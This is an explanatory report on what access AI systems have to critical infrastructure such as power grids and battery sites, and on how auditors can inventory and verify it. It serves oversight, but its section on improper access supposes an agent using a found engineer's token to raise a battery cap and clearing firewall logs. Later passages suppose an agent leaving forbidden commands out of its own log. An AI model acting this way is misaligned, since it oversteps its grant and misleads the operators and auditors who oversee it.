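# What access AI systems have to critical infrastructure, and how to audit it

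## What access means and how an AI system gets it

An AI system has access to critical infrastructure when it can read data from the systems that supply services such as electricity, water, payments and telephone, or change how those systems behave. This includes both a program that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand and one that can open a circuit breaker. Auditing this access means finding out which AI systems an operator runs, what each of them can do, and whether the records match what the operator believes.

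### What counts as critical infrastructure

A 2001 US law defines critical infrastructure as physical or virtual systems and assets so vital to the country that losing them would badly weaken its security, its economy, or public health or safety. The federal government has designated 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, communications and financial services. Private companies own much of the infrastructure in these sectors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), so they control most of the permissions and logs an auditor needs.

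The definition leaves much open to interpretation. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department's list of critical assets had grown from 160 entries to 77,069 in three years and included petting zoos. San Francisco had listed its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York City had listed subway stations individually. According to the Congressional Research Service, policy has since shifted somewhat from listing assets towards protecting functions, such as keeping the power on. Functions are usually the better guide to AI access, because one cloud platform may control hundreds of small batteries, none of which would be listed as a critical asset on its own.

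As of August 2026, AI was not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. That month, the group Americans for Responsible Innovation called in a report for AI to be designated as one (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). The proposed sector would include frontier models, data centres and AI-specific hardware, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026).

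### How a site is laid out

A power station or waterworks has two kinds of computing, ordinary office IT and operational technology (OT). NIST, the US standards institute, defines OT as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do.

Engineers usually draw the two as a stack of levels called the Purdue model. Level 0, at the bottom, contains the sensors, valves, motors and breakers. Level 1 contains the controllers, which are rugged computers that read the sensors and drive the equipment. At Level 2, operators monitor and control one process from screens. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian, a database of past readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the office and business networks, with their email, billing and planning software.

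A well-run site has a buffer network with firewalls between the office network and everything below it, so that no office computer communicates directly with a controller. Staff connecting from outside go through a guarded intermediate machine. Where data only needs to flow out, engineers can make the transfer one-way.

Real sites are less orderly than the diagram, and published versions of the diagram differ. According to Tripwire's *Revisiting the Relevance of the Industrial DMZ (iDMZ)*, the original 1990 publication put the operator's console at Level 1, while some current diagrams put it at Level 3. An auditor therefore learns little from the statement that an AI system "sits at Level 3" without a network diagram of the particular site.

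*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, describes where each type of model is usually used. Predictive models typically run at Levels 0 to 3, and some modern controllers run small pre-trained ones to spot anomalies or balance loads. Language models typically run at Levels 4 and 5, possibly on data that the operator has exported from the plant.

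### Four things that must hold together

An AI model on its own turns input into text or numbers. To affect a physical system, it also needs four things at the same time: software that runs it and gives it tools, a network path to the target, a credential the target accepts, and permission to do something that affects the system.

Software turns a language model into an AI agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies, describes an agent as a language model together with external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. The model outputs a request to use a tool, the software runs the tool and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. Many agents find and call tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol.

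Credentials and permissions are easy to confuse. In the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) distinguish identification (which agent is this?), authentication (can it prove it?) and authorisation (what may it do?). They also ask how least privilege, the rule that each identity gets only the permissions its task needs, can be applied to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. That question is still open. According to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (some US government pages of 2026 write "SI" for AI), NIST's cybersecurity centre has published a summary of the replies and takes further comments on a rolling basis.

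### A worked example: charging a battery

A large battery site typically has racks of battery modules, a battery management system that monitors them, a power conversion system that connects them to the grid, and an energy management system that coordinates the rest (Fawwad, 2026, *Resilient Battery Energy Storage for Renewable-Rich Grids*). The energy management system, or site controller, directs the other parts. It often has a cloud connection to a fleet controller that runs many sites at once, according to the Department of Energy's *Battery Energy Storage Systems Report*.

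Suppose an AI agent runs inside the fleet controller. Electricity is cheap at noon, so the model outputs a request to charge the battery at 20 megawatts. The agent's software passes the request to a tool, a small program that writes a new charging setpoint (the target value the equipment follows). The tool sends the number over the network to the site controller, along with a token belonging to a service account, an account for software rather than a person. The site controller checks the token and looks up whether this account may write the charging setpoint. It then accepts the 20 megawatts and divides them among the inverters, the devices that convert grid current for the batteries, and the battery starts to charge.

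Now remove one thing at a time.

- Without the tool, the model can still produce the sentence "charge at 20 megawatts", but the sentence ends up on a screen and nothing happens until a person types the number in.
- With the firewall closed to the fleet controller, the request never arrives, and the site carries on with its last schedule or whatever fallback its engineers chose.
- With the token cancelled, the request arrives and the site controller refuses it. If logging is on, the refusal leaves an entry.
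- With a read-only account, the agent can see how full the battery is, but the site controller rejects the new setpoint.

For an AI system to have access, the equipment must also accept the commands that the system's account is permitted to send. Operator screens at battery sites, for example, can have a local-only setting, which the Department of Energy lists next to the local emergency stop. While that setting is on, a setpoint sent remotely should have no effect, whatever the account's permissions.

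Removing any one of the four ends access by that route only. A site may have a second route through the manufacturer's cloud service, with a different account, so the auditor has to run the same test on each route. Cancellation can also take effect late. Some systems check permissions once at start-up and then rely on the stored result, so an account may keep working after its owner believes it has been cancelled. The Australian Signals Directorate warns about this weakness. Some older industrial controllers require no credential, so a network path is nearly all an AI system needs to reach them.

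Even with all four in place, the agent does not have full control. The battery management system can intervene when cells get too hot or too full, and the operator can isolate that system from outside communication, as Idaho National Laboratory's *Battery & Energy* notes. Once it is isolated, an agent that can write the charging setpoint cannot access that protection.

### Six levels of access

Asking whether an AI "has access" invites a yes or no that is rarely useful. The working scale here has six levels.

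| Level | What the AI system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing reaches the infrastructure | A chatbot that drafts letters in a water company's press office |
| Read | Retrieve data | A language model that answers questions from a database of battery readings |
| Advise | Put a recommendation before a person who decides | A model that recommends taking a generator out of service for repair |
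| Act after approval | Prepare a command that goes out once a person approves it | An agent that drafts a routing change for a telephone network engineer to release |
| Act alone within limits | Issue commands inside bounds that someone else has set | An agent that sets battery charging anywhere from 0 to 20 megawatts |
| Administer | Change permissions or limits | An agent that can raise the 20-megawatt cap, or create new accounts in a cloud data centre |

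An access level applies to a particular connection. One agent may be able to read data from the whole grid, control a single battery on its own, and have no access to anything else. The safe way to assign a level is by what the permission allows, even if the agent has never used most of it.

A database account with no permission to write is a stronger safeguard than a prompt instruction plus a filter, because it prevents changes to the data whatever query the model produces. *Large Language Model Assisted Operational Monitoring for Battery Energy Storage* (Akhtar, Rafy and Srivastava, 2026) describes a language model that turned operators' questions into database queries about a battery-equipped feeder. The model used test-bed data and was kept outside the control loop. It was instructed to generate only queries that read data, and a rule-based validator checked each query before it ran.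 In the main test, all 20 queries were valid and stayed within the approved views of the data, and 19 retrieved what the operator meant. But the validator rejected only seven of ten unsafe or unsupported prompts. The other three would not necessarily have altered data, since "unsupported" includes harmless requests for fields that do not exist.

Further up the scale, *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a research agent that responds to intrusions in OT networks. Its developers trained it on 14 days of traffic. It uses six packet counts to decide whether to reboot a live process. Although its inputs and choices are very narrow, it still counts as acting alone because a reboot interrupts physical work.

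### Older machine learning and language-model agents

Much of the AI in infrastructure is statistical forecasting, optimisation and machine learning, rather than the kind of AI people now picture. CISA notes that these methods have been part of infrastructure engineering for many years. A demand forecaster, for example, might use weather and past consumption to produce one number for each hour of the next day, and an engineer can list everywhere those numbers go.

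A language-model agent is harder to predict because it chooses which tools to call and in what order. The same input can also produce different outputs, because developers usually build some randomness into language models. An auditor therefore can't list the agent's outputs in advance and has to list its tools and credentials instead.

An AI system's age and sophistication are poor guides to its access. A conventional control routine at Level 1 may act with no person involved, while the newest language model in the same company may only summarise reports. *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (2026) collects research that illustrates this. In some of the systems it covers, a language model gives advice but cannot switch anything on or off. In another, by El Makroum and colleagues, a language model commits the schedules of a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car charger. These systems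 differ in access because their builders connected the model to different things.

Some systems combine the two kinds. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes a vehicle-charging agent in which a language model extracts arrival times and energy needs from a typed request, passes them to a conventional solver, and explains the resulting schedule. Every number the agent reports must come from the solver. In *Large Language Model-Empowered Intelligent Agent for Adaptive Fast-Charging Control of Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2026), a small language model chooses the charging action itself and software translates its output into battery commands, so far only in simulation. Both systems would be hard to classify in an inventory that separates "old AI" from "new AI".

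### Live access and indirect influence

An AI system has live access when it can change what equipment is doing now through a connection open to it. It has indirect influence when other software automatically acts on its output, such as a forecast, a setting or a piece of code.

*LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (2026) describes a language model that helps control a virtual power plant, a group of solar panels, batteries and flexible loads run as one. Every 30 minutes the model picks a conservative, balanced or proactive mode for each of four resources in the plant. An optimiser then calculates the actual dispatch every five minutes. For the battery, "conservative" caps discharge at 245 kilowatts, 70% of the 350-kilowatt maximum, and "proactive" allows the full 350. The model never issues a power figure, but switching the battery between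 these two modes changes the cap by 105 kilowatts for the next six dispatches. The model therefore has live access to the mode and indirect influence over the power.

An AI system's access lasts longer when it writes control code than when it sends commands itself. *Evolving LLM-Derived Control Policies for Residential EV Charging and Vehicle-to-Grid Energy Optimization* (2026) describes a language model that writes the control policy for a car charger. The model learns from a rule-based controller that, among other things, sends energy back to the grid when the price passes $0.35 per kilowatt-hour. Once an operator installs such a policy, it runs without the model, which no longer needs a path, a credential or a permission. Cancelling the model's token therefore doesn't stop the code, although it would stop an agent from sending further commands.

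Indirect influence therefore falls outside the four-part test and will not appear in a list of permissions. The battery's log shows the optimiser's account but not the AI that influenced it. To find the influence, an auditor has to follow each AI output downstream to the first component that acts on it without a person in between.

### Three kinds of improper access

Reports of AI "getting into" infrastructure run together three situations that call for different responses.

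Sometimes the grant, meaning the recorded permission, is too broad, and the agent uses it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has write access across the file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both without breaking into anything, because its permissions allow it. This access is authorised on the permission list, and the fault lies with whoever issued the grant.

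An agent can also exceed the access it was granted. Suppose the battery agent finds a maintenance engineer's token in a configuration file and uses it to raise the charging cap. The site controller accepts the token, but nobody gave the agent the right to make that change. This is unauthorised access in the strict sense. A valid credential doesn't show that the agent had permission, so an auditor has to compare what the agent did with what someone with the authority to decide had allowed.

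Attacks that use AI tools are a separate matter, because the attacker's AI is not the operator's system and will not appear on any list of the operator's systems. Attackers already use AI to find vulnerabilities and target industrial controllers, according to *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 industry report by the OT Cyber Coalition. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes AI models reaching a control network in an isolated laboratory. This is evidence of what such tools can do, but not of access to any working site.

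A single incident can fall into more than one category. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's access, which is enough to change contracts and approve payments. The company granted too much access, and the attacker is a person who may have used no AI. The audit log looks legitimate because every entry is under the trusted agent's name.

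## Fixing the audit question and listing the AI systems

Operators tend to describe their AI too vaguely for anyone to check. For example, "Our AI cannot touch the grid" doesn't specify which AI systems, equipment and dates it covers, or what counts as touching. An auditor's first job is to replace it with a claim that can be checked against records. The second is to list the company's AI systems, because a claim about "our AI" can't be verified if the list is incomplete.

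### What makes a claim auditable

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and period it covers
- the records that would settle it, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. All four must be fixed before anyone reads a record. Otherwise, an operator that found an awkward command could change the scope to exclude it. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails because it names no policy that defines "safe".

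The method comes from professional assurance work, where auditors accept a job only after checking that the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. Identifying who or what wrote each record is especially important with AI agents, because an agent often keeps the only log of its own actions and may even record its own approvals.

In Zhao's teaching example, a firm says that a person approves every external email its document agent sends. The auditable version of this claim covers only emails with attachments sent outside the firm in March 2026. Each email must be covered by a grant that names the recipient and the attachment and that a signed-in person approved beforehand. This version is narrower because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several emails at once. Most claims become narrower when rewritten this way, and the verdict then applies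 only to the narrower claim.

### A grid claim, rewritten

Take a fictional electricity company with 12 substations that says its AI cannot touch the grid. An auditor might rewrite the claim like this.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as stated | "Our AI cannot touch the grid." |
| Policy and version | Policy G-2, version 4: no command to a substation controller may come from an AI system's account |
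| Actions and period | Every command that controllers at the 12 substations received from 1 to 31 October 2026 |
| Records and writers | Command log (the gateway that every command must pass); account register (the identity team); AI inventory (the auditor) |
| Decision rule | One genuine command from an AI system's account contradicts the claim. Support requires evidence that the gateway recorded every command in October, and a match between each command's account and a person or a non-AI program. Anything else is undecidable |
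| Out of reach | Whether an employee typed in a figure that an AI recommended, or let an AI use their own login |

The rewriting has changed "cannot" to "did not", and the two claims need different evidence. An auditor tests permissions to find out whether an AI system could have sent a command. Zhao notes that a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only the record of a run shows what it did.

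This claim can be supported even if a dispatcher follows an AI forecast all month (see the last row of the table). A company that wants to rule out that kind of influence has to make a second claim and support it with different records.

### The three verdicts

Suppose the gateway log contains a switching command from 14 October, and the account register shows that the account used belongs to a maintenance-planning agent. Once the auditor confirms the entry is genuine, it contradicts the claim. This is true even if half the month's log is missing, because the missing entries couldn't change the fact that the command was issued.

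Proving a violation is harder when the violation is the absence of something, such as an approval. The log that should hold the approval must be complete for the period, because otherwise the approval might be among the lost entries. In Zhao's example, one email has no grant in a complete log, which contradicts the firm's claim. Another email is from an hour whose log was lost in a storage migration, so its verdict is undecidable, and the lost log is a separate finding.

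To return "supported", an auditor needs evidence about every action. Suppose the auditor has only the agent's own log, which lists 3,000 commands, all permitted. The log would look the same if the agent had also sent a forbidden command and left it out, so no rule that reads only this log can return "supported" without the risk of being wrong. Zhao proves this, and the proof holds even if the agent signs its log, since a signature protects only the entries in the log. An auditor therefore needs a record that the agent and its team don't write and that would show any violating action.

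Undecidable verdicts will probably be common, at least at first. An account that staff share with an agent is enough to cause one, because the log can't show whether a person or the agent sent a command. The auditor names the record that would have settled the question, so the operator can start keeping it.

Zhao has not tested the method on a real deployment. The method also doesn't cover sampling, which an auditor may need if there are millions of grid commands to review.

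### How complete existing lists are

The substation claim depends on the AI inventory. If the inventory omits the maintenance agent, the agent's account and commands will look like those of any other program.

Few infrastructure companies seem to have done this work. *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (Nozomi Networks, 2026) reports that only 11.9% of respondents to a Takepoint Research survey had formally reviewed which AI-driven decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operations. Nozomi sells security products for industrial networks and co-sponsored the survey. A Cisco survey of more than 1,000 OT decision-makers found that 61% of industrial organisations run AI in live operations (RCR Wireless, 2026). Because the two surveys had different samples, they only suggest that using AI is much more common than formally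 reviewing it.

US federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI systems, but many have struggled to do so. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories for fiscal 2022. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. The Internal Revenue Service's inventory was still incomplete this year, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

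Two of the fiscal 2022 inventories included things the agencies later decided were not AI, so it helps to define AI before listing systems. CISA's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), a guide to listing industrial equipment, likewise starts by setting the inventory's boundaries and what counts as an asset. A broad definition that covers old demand-forecasting software as well as language models is safer, because an auditor can remove a harmless entry in minutes.

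### Searching the company's own records

Purchase records are the easiest place to start. They show the AI that a company knowingly pays for, such as a forecasting service, but miss free tools, subscriptions that employees pay for themselves, and anything the company's engineers built. A list of installed software can also miss AI systems. Canale and Soulis (2026) point out in *Detecting Shadow AI* that a working agent can be a few dozen lines of Python with no installer.

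The auditor can next check service accounts and the keys that programs use to call AI models. This means finding out which program uses each model key and which program uses each account that can send commands to equipment. Checking the accounts also finds older machine learning systems, which may have no model key. But an agent on an employee's computer usually acts with that employee's permissions and needs no account of its own, so this search will miss it. CISA recommends that logs identify AI systems separately from people and ordinary machines, which would make the search much easier.

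### Searching the connections

Firewall and proxy logs show traffic to the companies that host AI models. Discovery tools match this traffic against a catalogue of known services. Canale and Soulis describe several gaps:

- The log shows a connection but not the program behind it, so an approved application and an unapproved script look the same if they use the same provider.
- A laptop away from the company network may not appear.
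- Relay services can put an unfamiliar name in front of a well-known provider.
- A model that runs on a local machine sends no traffic out.

The last gap is serious in a power station or waterworks, where a predictive model inside a controller doesn't need to contact a model provider.

Scanning the computers themselves can find more. Canale and Soulis built a Windows scanner that looks for signs of AI agents, such as a program that both communicates with a known AI service and runs commands. They tested it on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, including lookalikes that behaved exactly like agents but contacted a non-AI service. Over five runs, the scanner found every agent most of the time and flagged none of the lookalikes. Two simpler rules based only on behaviour flagged all of them. An agent that ran intermittently appeared in only about one scan in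 three, and the scanner could not detect agents inside a Linux environment on the same machine. The scanner is also meant for office computers, and most industrial controllers don't run Windows.

Suppliers often keep a remote connection to equipment they sold or maintain. Firewall rules reveal many of these connections. CISA advises operators to inspect the site physically as well as survey the network, and an inspection may find a modem that no diagram includes. These checks don't show what runs at the supplier's end. Commands from a battery manufacturer's cloud look the same whether an engineer, a fixed schedule or an AI agent chose them, so the auditor has to ask the supplier, preferably under a contract that requires it to answer.

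### AI inside products, staff use and code

Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, and some of these need an internet connection to work. CISA advises operators to get the contract to include details of the AI features, a software bill of materials (a list of the product's software components), the location of any hosted model and a way to switch the features off. Security products also belong in this search. In a 2026 survey of critical infrastructure organisations by the security firm Bridewell, 36% used AI to automate incident response, according to Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report*.

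These documents describe a product as it was at purchase, and updates can add AI later. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 managers and specialists at 27 Australian energy, water and communications operators between December 2025 and April 2026. Several described vendors switching on AI features in software the company had already approved. One said the mention of AI could be buried in small text, and another said vendors changed the underlying model whenever they wanted. So the auditor has to repeat this search after major updates.

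The same interviews are the best recent evidence on unapproved AI use in infrastructure companies. Interviewees at 26 of the 27 operators reported it, and the other operator had blocked unapproved tools early. Employees mostly used chatbots for drafting, research and help with code, though some had uploaded engineering drawings. No interviewee reported an unapproved AI agent.

That last result is weaker than it sounds because the interviewees were mostly senior and could only describe what had reached them. Some said that administrators installed tools without approval. One said that employees had built their own AI document-search systems, which became known only when they wanted to share them. Software that monitors for sensitive data leaving the company detects some of this activity, and one operator counted more than 1,300 alerts in a month. The software doesn't cover personal phones,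 and several interviewees thought that a strict ban would push more AI use onto those phones.

The last place to look is the control software. Code that a language model wrote runs without the model, so none of the searches above will find it. Change records can help if a coding agent labeled its changes, but they won't show that an engineer pasted in code from a chatbot. Using AI to write code is probably common in software generally. Canale and Soulis cite an estimate that between 22% and 29% of 128,018 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub use coding agents, though this is weak evidence about substations. The auditor often cannot establish what wrote old code, but the operator can require the change record for any new code to name any AI tool involved and the engineer who reviewed the result.

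### What to record about each system

CISA lists 14 high-priority fields for each industrial device, including its role, network address, open ports, user accounts and logging. None covers whether the device contains AI. An AI inventory can refer to the device's existing entry by asset number and add the fields below, which are filled in for a fictional battery-charging agent.

| Field | Example entry |
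|---|---|
| Model, version and host | Language model, version 3.1, on the supplier's cloud |
| Software and tools | Fleet controller, with a tool that writes charging setpoints |
| Access level of each connection | Site controller: act alone, 0 to 20 megawatts. Price feed: read |
| Account or key | Service account fleet-07 |
| Grant | Head of operations, 3 March 2026, for charging only |
| Owner | A named engineer |
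| First component to act on its output without a person | Site controller |
| Records and their writers | Agent log (supplier); command log (site controller) |
| How to stop it | Cancel the token, or set the site to local-only |
| Searches that found it | Purchase records, service accounts |
| Last confirmed | 2 November 2026; check again after any update |

Each entry has a date because entries become outdated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which covers audits of the companies that build the most advanced models, warns that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that each finding state its assumptions and lapse when one of them stops being true. For the battery agent, a new model version or a wider grant of access would be enough to make a finding lapse.

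### Estimating what the search missed

Because the inventory records which searches found each system, the auditor can estimate how many systems all the searches missed. Suppose purchase records show 40 AI systems and a search of service accounts finds 30, with 24 on both lists. Together the lists contain 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different systems.

Of the 30 systems in the accounts search, 24 were also in the purchase records, which is 80%. If purchase records capture 80% of all the company's AI systems, and they captured 40, the total is 40 / 0.8 = 50. In general:

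estimated total = (first list × second list) / overlap = (40 × 30) / 24 = 50

So about four systems are probably missing from both lists. Biologists use the same method to count the fish in a lake, by marking one catch and checking how many fish in the next are marked. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. Its standard error is about three systems, so the real total could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to the mid-50s.

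The formula assumes that being on one list makes a system neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Companies often break this assumption. If the IT department creates a service account whenever it approves a purchase, the same systems will appear on both lists, making the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Missed matches make the estimate too high. If the auditor fails to match four shared systems because their names differ between the lists, the overlap falls to 20 and the estimate rises to 60. The method works best with lists that different teams compiled for different purposes, and its result should be treated as a rough check on whether to keep looking.

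### Systems that someone has hidden

The estimate misses any system that someone has deliberately kept off both lists, because only systems with some chance of appearing on each list affect the result. Suppose the company has ten such systems on top of the 50. The lists still contain 40 and 30 systems with 24 in common, so the formula still gives 50 when the true number is 60, and it would give 50 however many systems were hidden.

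Repeating the same scan helps find agents that appear intermittently, but not agents that the scanner can't detect. An agent that appears in one scan out of three has about a 98% chance of appearing at least once in ten independent scans.

Random log sampling starts from the commands that reached the equipment, so it doesn't depend on anyone's list of AI systems. The auditor draws entries at random from the gateway's command log and traces each to the person or program that sent it. If a hidden system sent 1% of the commands, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99^300). If it sent one command in 10,000, the chance is about 3%. Sampling is therefore a good way to find a hidden system that runs something every day, but it will probably miss one that has acted once. For rare and dangerous commands, such as changes to protection settings, the auditor should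 check every entry.

If the auditor can trace all 300 sampled commands to known senders, they can reasonably conclude that hidden systems sent less than about 1% of the logged commands. This doesn't establish that every logged command came from a known sender, and it doesn't cover commands missing from the log.

Staff reports can reveal systems that leave almost nothing in the logs, since someone probably installed them or gave them a login. That person may not speak up if they expect to be punished. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people worldwide, which Canale and Soulis cite, 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, and 61% had avoided revealing their use. A reporting channel that protects people from punishment and keeps their names from their managers should bring in more reports, though it's hard to say how many. The auditor has to verify each report and can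 then use the confirmed ones to check the inventory. If staff report five real systems and only three are already listed, the earlier searches missed two.

A company determined to deceive its auditor may still succeed. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers, and an auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

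## What access AI has to power grids

Public records are detailed enough to place a few grid AI systems on the access scale. The language-model tools documented in control rooms read data and advise people. Software that acts on its own mostly does so outside control rooms, on batteries, customers' devices and local networks. Much of it is probably conventional optimisation that uses forecasts from a machine-learning model.

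Control of a power grid is divided among several kinds of company. A system operator balances supply and demand across a region and instructs power stations and line owners. Utilities own most of the wires and switches. Aggregators control groups of customers' batteries, car chargers and thermostats.

### Genie, the California operator's assistant

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) uses a set of language-model agents called Genie to help review outage requests. A company submits a request before it takes a generator or line out of service, usually for maintenance, and CAISO checks how the loss would affect the grid and the electricity market. Headlines about AI "managing outages" in California refer to reviewing these requests, not to handling blackouts.

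CAISO, which runs most of California's grid, is also the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, under the name RC West. According to Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, RC West receives more than 500 new generation outage requests and 200 new transmission outage requests a day, and about 3,000 outages are active at any time. Reviewing each day's outages takes roughly 40 hours of staff time. The figures come from a 2026 conference panel where CAISO adviser Gopakumar Gopinathan presented the project. Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, which sells the AI software Genie.

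Khuhro describes four types of agent:

- The Workflow Agent reviews the day's outages each night and writes a report that flags anomalies.
- The Advisor Agent answers questions about operating procedures and past outages, with citations.
- The Recon Agent monitors critical outages and alerts staff when conditions change.
- "Autonomous" agents combine these functions and start when an event or the coordinating software triggers them.

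Each night Genie analyses 500 or more next-day requests in under eight minutes. It checks each request's modelling and market impact and compares it with earlier requests. It also searches the text, including engineers' free-form notes, for keywords from CAISO's own dictionary of terms, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. Staff have the results before they start their day, and can also question Genie through a chatbot or view a map of each area's spare generating capacity. The reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and have final authority.

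During the 2025 pilot, CAISO's own *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* (Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan) said that operators would still make the final decisions and Genie would only advise them. It describes Genie as a tool that uses past requests, operating procedures and public price data to spot anomalies and recommend next steps.

CAISO provides less support for the claim that the whole system is in production. Khuhro describes the spare-capacity view as live, but in CAISO's *RC West Summer 2026 Readiness Meeting* (2026), slides dated 20 May, RC West was still "testing a new AI tool" that monitors next-day capacity. The slides don't name the tool, and the testing may have ended before the panel met. The August slides for CAISO's *RC West Oversight Committee Public Session* (2026) don't mention Genie, though that meeting was mostly about emergencies and working groups. Genie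 is probably in daily use, but the public evidence comes mainly from the company that sells it.

It is also unclear how well Genie works. Khuhro reports that looking up a procedure now takes seconds instead of minutes, but he gives no error rate. He also gives no figure for any reduction in the total time staff spend reviewing outages, which was the first thing CAISO planned to measure, according to Latitude Media.

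### What Genie could affect

Genie's access level is "advise", as far as the published accounts show. The word "autonomous" in OATI's description refers to what starts an agent, not to any power to change the grid. An auditor would confirm the access level by checking whether Genie's account can edit or approve a request in the outage system. OATI also supplies that system and is working on RC West's software for relieving overloaded lines, so the auditor would check that these products don't share an account.

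Advice can matter a great deal when its recipient has wide powers. In June 2026, when a wildfire led to overloaded lines in NV Energy's area, RC West ordered that some customers' power be cut off. In July it limited the SunZia project's output to 1,064 megawatts. CAISO's August slides list both orders and don't connect either with AI.

Genie is more likely to cause harm by missing an error in a request. The details in each request feed into market operations and reliability studies, and Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan warn that inaccurate requests can cause problems in real time. If Genie misses an error and a busy reviewer trusts its report, the error could affect both the market operations and the studies. An auditor could test for this by submitting requests with known errors to a test copy of the system, then counting how many errors Genie flags and how many reviewers catch without Genie.

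### Laboratory assistants and other utility tools

Some laboratories are designing AI systems that do more than give advice. The US government's National Laboratory of the Rockies is developing an assistant called eGridGPT. *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a December 2025 slide deck by Kroposki, describes how eGridGPT combines language models with a digital twin, a simulation of the real grid. The assistant's planned uses include running 1,000 outage scenarios in 30 minutes and sorting 1,000 alarms an hour.

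The same laboratory's alarm tool displays yes-or-no questions for the operator. In Kroposki's example, several substations stop sending measurements, lines overload and the grid's frequency falls. The questions are whether to restart a data link, re-run a power-flow calculation, and redispatch generation. If answering "yes" carries out the action, the tool's access level is "act after approval". But redispatching changes how much power generators produce, while re-running the calculation changes nothing on the grid. An auditor should therefore record what each "yes" does, rather than only one access level for the whole tool. The slides don't name any control room that has adopted the tool.

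Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory have language-model agents call conventional power-flow solvers. An agent looks for overloaded lines or voltage problems, examines generator settings, and re-runs the analysis with its proposed fix. The solver is needed because, according to Khuhro's account of the panel, the laboratory finds that language models invent types of grid data that don't exist and sometimes ignore instructions.

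Utilities also use language models in less sensitive areas. Southern California Edison (SCE) built a chatbot called Orca for the engineers who run its telecommunications network. They use it to query device information and troubleshoot faults, according to *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory report by Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025). Orca runs on SCE's own servers. SCE's project slides list "device logins" among its data sources. An auditor would want to know whether these are records of who logged in or the credentials themselves, because credentials could give Orca a route to the devices.

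The first reported use of AI at California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant was to help the plant comply with regulations, according to The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025). In Britain, Octopus Energy's chatbot was handling 44% of customer inquiries, as Stewart and colleagues report. Such a chatbot may have access to a lot of personal data without having any access to the grid.

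Other tools affect the grid years after they are used. Southwest Power Pool, a system operator in the central United States, is working with Hitachi and NVIDIA on software to study how new power stations would affect the network. These studies take 18 to 27 months, and the operator hopes to cut that by up to 80%. The software's results could influence which power stations get connected, though it can't operate a switch.

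### Where software acts alone

Stewart and colleagues write that the industry is still cautious about letting AI optimise the grid on its own, but they say one system at Entergy Louisiana does. It uses smart-meter data to predict which local transformers are about to fail, and has reportedly prevented 536 outages by automatically rerouting power and isolating problems.

This may be a case of AI operating a local network without human approval, but the description doesn't make this certain. A learned model might predict the transformer failure while a conventional switching scheme, which doesn't need machine learning, reroutes the power. The system also sends out repair crews, so people are involved in the response. An auditor would have to find out which program sent the switching commands and whether the learned model triggered them.

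Battery trading involves far more power. Battery capacity on CAISO's grid grew from about 500 megawatts in 2020 to 13,000 in December 2024, according to CAISO's *2024 Special Report on Battery Storage* (2025), and reached 15,861 in 2025, according to its *2025 statistics* (2026). The California Energy Commission's *California surpasses 21,000 megawatts of battery resources supporting the state’s electric grid* (2026) gives a statewide total of more than 21,000 megawatts by August 2026, which isn't directly comparable because CAISO runs the grid for only about 80% of California. None of these figures measures how much of the capacity AI controls.

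Companies sell AI products, such as Fluence's Mosaic, that decide how a battery should take part in the electricity market. Typically, a learned model forecasts prices and an optimiser turns the forecast into bids. The system operator's market software then chooses among everyone's bids, traditionally by using mathematical programming to search for the cheapest combination that respects the grid's limits. The bidding software may bid autonomously, but its effect on the battery depends on which bids the market accepts.

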